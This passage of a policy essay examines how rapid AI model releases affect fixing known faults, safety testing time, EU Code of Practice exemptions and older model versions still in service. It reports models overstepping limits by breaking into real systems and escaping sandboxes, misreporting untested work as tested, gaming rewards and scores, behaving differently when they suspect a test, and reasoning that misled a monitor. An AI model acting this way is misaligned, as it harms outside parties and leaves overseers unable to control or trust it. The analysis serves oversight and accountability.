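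Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the test used an unfinished model, and a developer correcting a finished one also has to preserve the behavior that customers rely on.

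Cheaper repairs could lead a developer to fix the current model instead of waiting for its successor. In the invented example, repairing the current model costs $200,000 more than building the repair into its successor, but the developer gains only $168,000 by acting early, so it waits. If automation halved the cost of both repairs, the difference would fall to $100,000 and the developer would repair the current model.

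Automation makes training methods and data cheaper to find, but the developer still has to check the finished model and help customers adapt. The agents also need some supervision. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

The method also needs a fault that somebody can measure quickly. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train and the agents had tests to optimize for. A fault that appears only after days of independent work would take far longer to test for, and one that nobody has noticed would have no test. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

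## Leaving the fix to the next model

In the invented example, the developer earns more by fixing the fault in the next model than by fixing it in the current one. Users benefit only if the next model includes the fix and the fix works. Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. Readers can compare successive cards to track some known faults from one model to the next.

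### Reasons to wait

The main reason to wait is that a better training method can benefit every later model. The developer also has to test the new model anyway, while repairing the old one would require a separate round of tests. Customers on a fixed snapshot have to switch to get a repair either way, and a new model gives them other reasons to switch. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs less than Fable 5.1 and produces output up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

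The main risk is that the repair in the next model fails. In the invented example, each short-lived model with the fault causes $1.44 million of harm. If each new model has a 50% chance of being repaired successfully, the fault survives in an average of one successor and causes another $1.44 million of harm. If the chance is 25%, it survives in an average of three successors and causes another $4.32 million of harm, of which the developer bears only a fifth.

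Repairing the current model first would show whether the method works. In the example, waiting is worth $32,000 more to the developer than repairing both models, and a successful repair in the next model is worth $288,000. So if a successful repair now raised the chance of success in the next model by more than 11 percentage points, the developer would do better to repair both.

### Self-harm conversations with Claude Fable 5

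Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) reported that the new model had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the main test, another Claude model plays a user whom Anthropic's experts have described in advance. The tested model passes a conversation only if it responds appropriately throughout.

Fable 5 passed 58% of these conversations without a system prompt, which is how API customers receive it. Mythos Preview, from April, passed 70%, and the older Sonnet 4.6 passed 74%. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own app, Fable 5 passed 96% because Anthropic had rewritten the system prompt there to deal with the faults. These rates come from constructed cases and don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

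Anthropic promised to do more than edit the prompt. In its summary of the card, it wrote of the faults, "we are working to address them in model training for future releases". The detailed discussion was less definite. One fault had responded less well to the prompt, and Anthropic called training against it "a consideration for future model releases".

Fable 5.1 came out 84 days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reported a pass rate of 60% without a system prompt and 94% on claude.ai, where Anthropic had again updated the prompt before launch. The individual faults changed more than the scores did:

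| Fault in June | Effect of the June prompt change | The model itself in September |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting substitutes for self-harm, which clinicians dispute | Less frequent | Less frequent than in Mythos 5 |
| Giving people's distress a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned | Less frequent | Not mentioned in the discussion of self-harm |
| Supporting people's reluctance to seek professional help | Partly reduced | Still sometimes supported their fears about seeking help |
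| Describing self-harm as an effective way to cope | Less effect than on the other faults | Still present, though often only implied |

By September, Anthropic had kept its promise only in part. The model made fewer disputed suggestions and was more likely to ask people directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. But it still made the kind of statement that the prompt had done least to prevent, and that therefore most needed retraining. Anthropic noted that when Fable 5.1 made such statements, it also discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support.

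Two of these faults were already familiar in June, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had supported people's reluctance to seek help, and described self-harm as effective, about as often as Mythos 5 did. Fable 5.1 was the newest Fable model until 9 November, so these faults lasted from April for about seven months, although neither Fable 5 nor Fable 5.1 was the newest for as long as three months.

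The scores are too imprecise to show whether training helped. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1's 60% with Mythos 5's 54%, but Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, scored 58%. All three scores have a margin of 14 points either way, so the true rate could have risen or fallen considerably. Even the drop from Mythos Preview's 70% could be due to chance. The judgments of the experts who read the conversations are better evidence that the model had become worse and later partly improved.

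A test of 50 conversations would give a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 conversations. Since a model plays the user, the extra conversations should cost little compared with training a new model.

Anthropic also revises its tests, so scores from different system cards may not be comparable. Mythos Preview passed 94% of self-harm conversations in April, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of its system card, but only 70% in the June card. Fable 5's score in the June card was 36 points below Mythos Preview's April score, but 12 points below Mythos Preview's score in the same card.

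### Other promises and new regressions

Anthropic made a firmer commitment about illegal drugs. Mythos 5 sometimes gave specific advice on how to use them when it judged that the person would go ahead anyway. Anthropic changed the prompt on claude.ai and said that making the change in training was "a priority for future releases". In September, Fable 5.1 did worse overall on harmful requests than July's Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs.

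The table compares how often Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 failed several tests, using the September card for both:

| Test | Fable 5, no system prompt | Fable 5.1, no system prompt | Fable 5 on claude.ai | Fable 5.1 on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests of all kinds | 3.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risky requests about disordered eating | 2.1% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Conversations about child safety | 12% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
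| Conversations about self-harm | 42% | 40% | 0% | 6% |

The first two increases without a prompt are too large to be chance, while the changes in the conversation tests are within the margins of error. Anthropic grades answers to harmful requests strictly, and many of the failed answers about drugs discouraged their use but still contained practical detail. Even so, the newer model gave more answers that Anthropic considers undesirable, in an area where the company had promised to improve training.

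People using claude.ai would hardly have noticed, because the system prompt made up nearly all the difference. That is good for them, but it may also reduce the incentive to retrain. Once Anthropic has protected its own app, most of the remaining harm is in other companies' products, where Anthropic probably bears a smaller share of it. Anthropic encourages those companies to add similar protections, but each has to do the work itself.

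The earlier imaginary case, in which Fable 5 lied about work it had not done, resembles a real one in the June card, where the model said it had tested some work from end to end but hadn't. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt asked it to state something it knew to be false, it more often complied if it judged the lie fairly harmless.

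A short cycle also leaves little time to learn from one model before work on the next is well advanced. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 22 days after Mythos 5.1's release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 47 days after that, which left time for some further training, but a fault that customers reported in October would have reached Anthropic late in development. Firefox fixes that were already finished missed releases for a similar reason.

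### Reckless behavior in Mythos 5 and its successors

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It published a fuller assessment in September.

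Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on). Mythos 5, whose behavior worried Anthropic most, repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, and it reported in the June card that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic had therefore been releasing models with a known fault of this kind, and the fault turned out to be worse in Mythos 5 than pre-release tests had suggested.

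To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could not complete without going beyond the systems it had permission to use. An auditor tried to provoke failures over 150 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action:

| Model | Released | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 82% |
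| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 33% |

The rate in Mythos 5.1 was 60% lower than in Mythos 5 but 50% higher than in Opus 4.7, so whether waiting for the next model worked depends on the baseline. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an outlier on its tests for these faults, and starting from an unusually bad model exaggerates the progress since. Even with 150 runs for each model, the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.1, and it can't explain the fall from Mythos 5's 82%.

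A low rate in this exercise doesn't mean Opus 4.7 is safe. In one of the real incidents, it recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results too. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might not take such actions on real systems, or they might persuade themselves that real systems were simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

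Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and the next version, Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also reports the improvement.

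Some of the fall may come from models that recognize a test and behave better because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's measurements of this in its audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

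Suppose the 43% figure also applied to the sandbox test, and that the model never misbehaved when it was influenced in this way. It would then have misbehaved in 5.4% of the remaining scenarios, still far below 39%. But using a broader measure, the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model had misbehaved only in the other 4%, it would have done so in 78% of them, and the improvement would disappear.

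That is an extreme assumption, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without changing what it does. But the calculation shows why the effect matters more than the frequency, and cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect.

### Fixing a fault without finding its cause

Anthropic searched training data and models going back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but couldn't find a single root cause. It found examples in records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing well. However, biased reasoning didn't become more common as that training went on, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding it.

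Anthropic then added more exercises in good behavior to the reinforcement learning, and biased reasoning fell on a test kept separate from the training. This is good evidence for waiting, because Anthropic can use the same exercises to train every later model. The exercises may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had the lowest rates on that test. Those two models also had nearly the same rate as each other in the simulated exercise, as did Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox test. Whatever helped therefore seems to have reached both product lines.

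A developer can reduce a fault without knowing its cause, but it then can't be sure that the reduction will last through changes to the data, the tasks or the size of the model. Anthropic had seen the fault before Mythos 5 and still didn't foresee how severe it would be in that model.

The decision to leave a fix to the next model depends heavily on how severe the fault is. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the risk from Fable 5's alignment as very low (alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developer intends). Anthropic disclosed the first incidents six days later. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. After its full investigation in September, Anthropic said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known faults could be.

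Those statements are compatible, since serious harm can be unlikely enough to keep the expected harm low. But if a developer postpones a repair because a fault seems minor, and the fault turns out to be serious, it has already waited weeks to fix it. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for the November model.

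External safeguards can make the wait for a fix less dangerous. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. However, one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's stated reasons led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 remained available after their successors came out, so the quality of these safeguards still mattered.

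### When OpenAI waited and when it didn't

OpenAI has sometimes retrained its current model and sometimes left the fix to later training. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it restored the previous version and left the broader problem to later training. To improve responses to people in distress, it retrained GPT-5, its newest model at the time. For GPT-4o, it relied on sending some sensitive conversations to a safer model. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, measures that don't depend on which model is answering.

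The GPT-5 repair provides some evidence against one reason for waiting, the fear that retraining a finished model will damage something else. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the versions of 15 August and 3 October on its standard safety tests. For requests that included images, the results were:

| Category | Safe answers, August version | Safe answers, October version |
|---|---|---|
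| Hate | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Illicit activity | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Planning attacks | 100% | 99.5% |
| Self-harm | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Erotic content | 99.0% | 99.6% |

No category changed by more than 0.8 percentage points, while the large improvements were in the kinds of conversation that OpenAI had set out to repair. By contrast, the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 raised failures on harmful requests by 2.3 points when Anthropic tested the models without a system prompt. These results suggest that replacing a model can cause more regressions than repairing it, presumably because the developer changes much more at once. They don't show that OpenAI did better work, because the tests are different.

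Retraining can still go badly, as it did with GPT-4o, but a developer can test the retrained version and keep the old one if the changes do more harm than good. If a new model handles conversations about self-harm slightly worse but is better at coding, and customers are waiting for it, the developer will find it harder to hold back.

### Whether alignment training carries over

A fix that a developer postpones has to work on new weights. It also has to work in situations other than those where the developer noticed the fault, because people will use the new model for other things. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found did work on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original ones, though the original models were small.

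The evidence on whether training carries over to new situations is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how they behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their own dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on one of these tests to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

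Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's scores on that test but not on separate audits of its behavior. A model that has learned what to do in one kind of case may not have learned anything that applies elsewhere.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's team that studies the inner workings of models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than the result of one experiment, but Lindsey can see how the company's methods work on its current models. Kutasov and colleagues showed that the right kind of training can produce broad improvement, but that doesn't mean Anthropic usually achieves it.

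Fast releases could make narrow fixes more common. A developer with 60 or 80 days until the next model can collect examples of a reported fault and train against them, but teaching the model the underlying principle may take longer. The new model would then score better on the test that revealed the fault but might still have the fault in other situations. A better score in the next system card is therefore much more convincing when the test cases differ from the training examples, as in Anthropic's separate test of biased reasoning.

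If a developer can make only narrow repairs, waiting loses much of its advantage. The developer would have to find and repair the fault again in each new model, under new conditions. That would lower *V* in the formula, so the $288,000 that the developer expected to gain from the successor would be too high.

### Telling a plan from neglect

A developer that plans to fix a fault in the next model may look the same from outside as one that ignores it, even after the next model is released, because the fix can fail. Without records of the work, outsiders can't tell from Fable 5.1's worse answers about drugs whether Anthropic tried to improve that part of the model's training and failed, or focused on something else.

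The following records would help, and Anthropic published some of them for the self-harm faults:

| Record | What Anthropic published about self-harm |
|---|---|
| What the fault is and how often it occurs | Four faults, with test scores for the whole area but not for each fault |
| Which model should get the repair | Only "future releases" |
| Who has protection until then | claude.ai users, with advice to API customers to add their own |
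| What the developer changed in training | No details for these faults |
| Results for the old and new models on the same test | Yes, but with margins of 14 points |
| What became of each fault | Three of the four |

Anthropic looks worse here partly because it published so much. A company that hadn't reported the faults in June would have had no promise about them to break in September. Penalizing developers for unkept promises without also requiring them to report faults would encourage them to disclose less.

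The second record would probably make the most difference. The phrase "future releases" sets no deadline, so Anthropic can't miss one. If it had named Fable 5.1, or any model released before a certain date, readers could have checked whether it followed through. A developer might reasonably refuse to guarantee that a repair will work, but it could still commit to trying one and reporting the result.

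The developer could show its experiments and staffing to outside assessors, who would report whether it had made a serious attempt at a fix, without making all its training methods public. Some researchers already review what developers disclose. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on how open and verifiable they are. The same reviewers could keep a list of promised repairs and check it at each release.

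Without such a list, old faults are easy to overlook. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, says he now concentrates on what is new in each. That is sensible when a card runs to more than 200 pages and another will follow in two months, but it can miss faults that persist from one model to the next. A developer with a real plan would still report on such a fault. It would also decide before the next release whether, if the fault remained, it would delay the model, add a safeguard for API customers as well, or explain why it was willing to release another model with the same fault.

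## Safety testing when releases come weeks apart

A developer can find out whether an old fault has survived in a new model only by testing the new model, so it pays for safety testing at every release. If it starts from scratch each time, three times as many releases cost three times as much to test. Some tests can be reused, though. A set of questions with an automatic grader is expensive to write and cheap to run again. With *n* releases a year, the yearly cost is

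*B* + *n* × *c*

where *B* is the cost of building and maintaining reusable tests and *c* is the remaining cost of testing each model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testing a model from scratch costs $2 million. Reusable tests cost $3 million a year to maintain and reduce the cost per model to $500,000.

| Releases a year | Testing each model from scratch | With reusable tests |
|---|---|---|
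| 2 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 6 | $12 million | $6 million |
| 12 | $24 million | $9 million |

Reusing automated tests saves nothing at two releases a year but more than 60% at twelve, so a developer that releases often has a strong reason to automate. It also has a reason to cut the testing it can't automate, mostly work by human experts, because it pays for that work again with every model.

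Anthropic used both kinds of test on Claude Mythos 5.1. To check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic reran three automated tests from earlier system cards. It also asked specialists to plan attacks with the model's help. In another test, five biologists paired with AI experts spent 16 hours working out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease.

Reusable tests become less useful over time. On one of the three, a set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so the test is now of little use for detecting when a model overtakes experts. Anthropic had recently updated this test to work with newer models. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but they show how easily a change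 in the test can be mistaken for a change in the model. Anthropic plans to drop another of the three tests because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

### The pace in 2026

The year's later releases from three companies show how little time now separates them:

| Date in 2026 | Model |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 |
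| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Early September | Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected users |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon |

Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app. OpenAI was releasing models at a similar pace. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Argon with GPT-6 Astra on 30 September, and by the time Neon came out, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra.

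In the summer of 2026, Google announced a plan to release models and updates almost monthly, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. A year earlier, it had taken seven months to get from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, according to Smith (2025), in *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*. But the pace is uneven even within Google. Fortune (2026) counted four of Google's cheaper Flash models released in 106 days, while Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had still not appeared in September.

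### How long testers get

AI developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice as one way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code includes a benchmark for how long to test the most capable models for very large-scale risks, such as biological attacks or loss of human control. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of these risks. Twenty business days is four weeks, the same as the interval between the releases of Argon and Carbon and a week longer than the interval between Carbon and Neon.

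A developer can test one model while people are using the previous one, so testing can take longer than the gap between releases. But if each model needs eight weeks of testing and a new one comes out every three weeks, the developer will have two or three models in testing at any time and will need enough staff to test them all at once.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but by then sometimes got less than a week, and it quotes one of them: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the newspaper's account to eight people familiar with the matter,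 who also described the tests as less thorough.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That could explain part of the change, since automated tests can get through a question set in hours, but it is less convincing for work in which people have to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves. Thirteen days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which some of its expert testers had thought felt slightly off. A longer trial might have given them time to find evidence of the problem.

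More recently, outside testers appear to have had more time. METR was already studying an early version of Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before its release. But the developer may keep training the model after early testing begins. For Mythos 5.1, most of the specialists who planned attacks used an earlier version without safety training, which Anthropic considered representative of the final model.

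A short schedule also leaves less room for interruptions. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It announced on 31 August that the evaluations had resumed and released Fable 5.1 the next day.

### Reports that came late or never

Outsiders who weren't part of the testing depend on what the developer publishes. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI will shut GPT-4.1 down after 21 months in service. Google published a first, short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, and xAI took six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers back to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

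A three-week delay did little harm with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed on Google's developer API for over seventeen months. Gemini 3.7 Flash was there for 56 days, so the same delay would have taken up more than a third of that time.

The EU Code has a similar problem. Developers normally have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model by the time they release it. The Office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, if the developer immediately provides an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. But the interim report doesn't need to include the full test results. If models come out as close together as Carbon and Neon, the Office might not get those results until the day the next model is released.

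### One review for many models

Developers can save effort by assessing all their models together every few months. Anthropic adopted this approach in February 2026. Its risk reports appear every three to six months and cover all its public models, as well as internal models that could pose significant extra risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic still writes a system card for each new model, describing how it changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that future industry-wide rules could also accept a single analysis for a broad category of models.

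Between 9 June and 9 November, Anthropic released at least five models: Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. At that rate, about one every 38 days, a risk report every three to six months would cover two to five releases.

Reviewing everything in service has advantages beyond cost. The review includes old models, which nobody would otherwise have a reason to reconsider after their release, and it can include models that have no release date. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August report revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily. The report also took the recent incidents into account, whereas tests tied to the next release might not have led Anthropic to revisit models that were already out.

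However, the reports go out of date quickly. The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and Opus 5 came out nine days later. Anthropic also judges its own arguments, although its Responsible Scaling Policy provides for outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains, "They decide what is a good argument," and doubts that the policy contains any firm commitments.

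Thresholds are another way to save work. Anthropic sets levels of dangerous ability and tests whether a model has reached them. If a model doesn't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip the most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, which measure how much more people can do with the model's help. If a model appears to have passed a threshold and the required protections are already in place, Anthropic may spend less time confirming that it has. This is sensible as long as the protections work, but it makes safety depend more on them, and Anthropic's filters once failed to run on one of its platforms for eleven months.

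The EU Code requires a developer to update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, and also when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as an incident or a material change in what the model can do. The six-monthly update isn't required if the model hasn't changed or if the developer will release a more capable one within a month. A company that releases a better model every month could use that second exemption indefinitely. It would still have to report on each new model, but the older ones would get no routine update, however many customers still used them. The developer must still monitor each model until retiring it.

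### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Under the EU Code, developers can also do less safety work for a model that closely resembles one they have already assessed. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

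The developer first needs a safe reference model. This must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about how the model works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

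1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard small increases that don't materially add to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or protections that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

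A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. The rule is reasonable in principle, since people would learn little from a full assessment of a slightly cheaper copy of a safe model, and the work would take testers away from models that need testing.

The danger is that small changes add up over successive releases. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a test of hacking ability, and the developer treats a gain of up to two points as negligible. If each of six successors gains two points and the developer compares each one with the model before it, all six gains count as negligible, even though the last model scores 72%. If the developer compares every successor with the original model instead, only the first successor's gain counts as negligible.

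The Code leaves some doubt about which models developers may use for comparison. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, which seems to rule out a chain of models that each rely on a comparison with the previous one. But every model must go through that assessment before release, and similarly safe models may skip parts of it, so a developer might argue that a model that skipped those parts has still completed it. The AI Office could remove this doubt by requiring every reference model to have been tested by outside evaluators.

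Averages can also hide changes. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index and Carbon scored 60, but Neon scored five points higher on one test of visual reasoning with both models at the same effort setting. To guard against this, the Code requires every relevant score to stay level, so the result depends heavily on which tests the developer runs. Carbon would have been a poor candidate in any case, since *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found large gains in coding and office work over earlier Gemini models.

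The third condition has a more serious weakness, because it covers only *known* differences in how models tend to behave. The quick tests measure what a model can do, and a model can become more reckless without becoming more capable. Anthropic's tests before release underestimated how reckless Mythos 5 was. A lightly tested model could have the same kind of fault and still meet the condition, because the developer would not know about it.

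If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped on the models that relied on it. Fable 5 was the newest Fable for less than half that time, so a model could rely on a comparison that no longer held for its whole time as the newest. The developer would still have to deal with serious incidents and unacceptable risks in the meantime.

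The same rule has a benefit for fixing known misbehavior, though. A repaired version of an existing model that behaves better and is no more capable than the original should easily meet all three conditions, while a more capable successor should usually fail at least one. Testing a repair therefore takes less work than testing a replacement, which slightly weakens the case for leaving every fix to the next model.

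### Testing that doesn't wait for a release

Anthropic does a good deal of its testing earlier than the final weeks before a release, when much of the discussion above assumes it happens. The company tests several versions of a model during training and considers the trend as well as the final result. In February 2026 it noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. It had detected similar reward gaming in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in that model's training.

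Even these early checks can fall behind. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing exercises for reinforcement learning faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to the exercises for about a month, which is a long pause for a company that releases a model every 38 days. It found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. Some flawed exercises still got through later, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

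Automated audits make it easier to compare many models at once. Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 also accepted people's claims to have permission for something more readily than Opus 5 did. A developer that runs the same audit on all its models can spot gradual drift that a comparison with only the previous model would miss, and including models released a year ago takes little extra work. But an audit can detect only the behavior its scenarios bring out. An outside partner, rather than the audit, caught Mythos 5.1 using a flaw in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as minor.

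The newest arrangement places outside assessors inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff much the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

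These assessors don't have to form an opinion in the days before a launch. They can follow one fault through several models, and could check whether a developer is working on a repair it has promised. The arrangements are only weeks old, so there is little to judge them by yet, and six people can't examine everything Anthropic does. Publication delays could also matter more than they seem to. Under the EU Code's rules for outside researchers, a developer can normally hold up findings for no more than 30 business days, or six weeks. If models kept following each other as quickly as Neon followed Carbon, two more could come out in that time.

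### Research that appears after the successor

Academic research is slower still. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, closed submissions for its 2025 meeting in mid-May and announced its decisions in mid-September. GPT-5 came out in between. Researchers can post a paper online without waiting for a decision, but they first have to design the study, run it and write it up.

Even researchers inside the companies publish about models that have been replaced. Chen and colleagues based their automated researchers on Claude Opus 4.8 and published in August 2026, after Opus 5 had come out. The problem is worst for laboratory studies. Blockchain News notes in its account of Anthropic's February policy that more powerful models are already out by the time trials in biology laboratories finish.

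These single cases don't show how often this happens, but a simple calculation gives an idea of how much the delay matters. Suppose researchers test a model on the day of its release and publish six months later. If the model is the newest for 60 days and in service for a year, its successor will have been out for four months by then, but customers will keep using the old model for another six. The findings would come too late for most of the publicity and for the developer's work on the next model, but in time for customers still using the old one. For a model like Gemini 3.7 Flash, the findings would appear four months after Google had removed it from its developer API.

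Researchers can make their work last longer by publishing the test along with the result, so that anyone can run it on the current model. A developer cannot then dismiss the finding because the original model is old.

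## Old model versions that stay in use

A test published months after a model's release is useful if people still use the model. Claude Fable 5 has had two successors, but Anthropic won't retire it before 9 June 2027. If Anthropic fixed a fault only in Fable 5.1 or 5.2, the fault can keep causing harm in Fable 5 until then.

### How a small share of use can cause most of the harm

The harm that a version does over some period, its exposure, is

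exposure = *uses* × *failure rate* × *harm per failure*

When a developer releases a successor, the old version gets fewer uses, but its failure rate stays the same. Suppose that people use a developer's models 10 million times a day and that 90% of this use has moved to a repaired version. These figures are invented:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a day | 1 million | 9 million |
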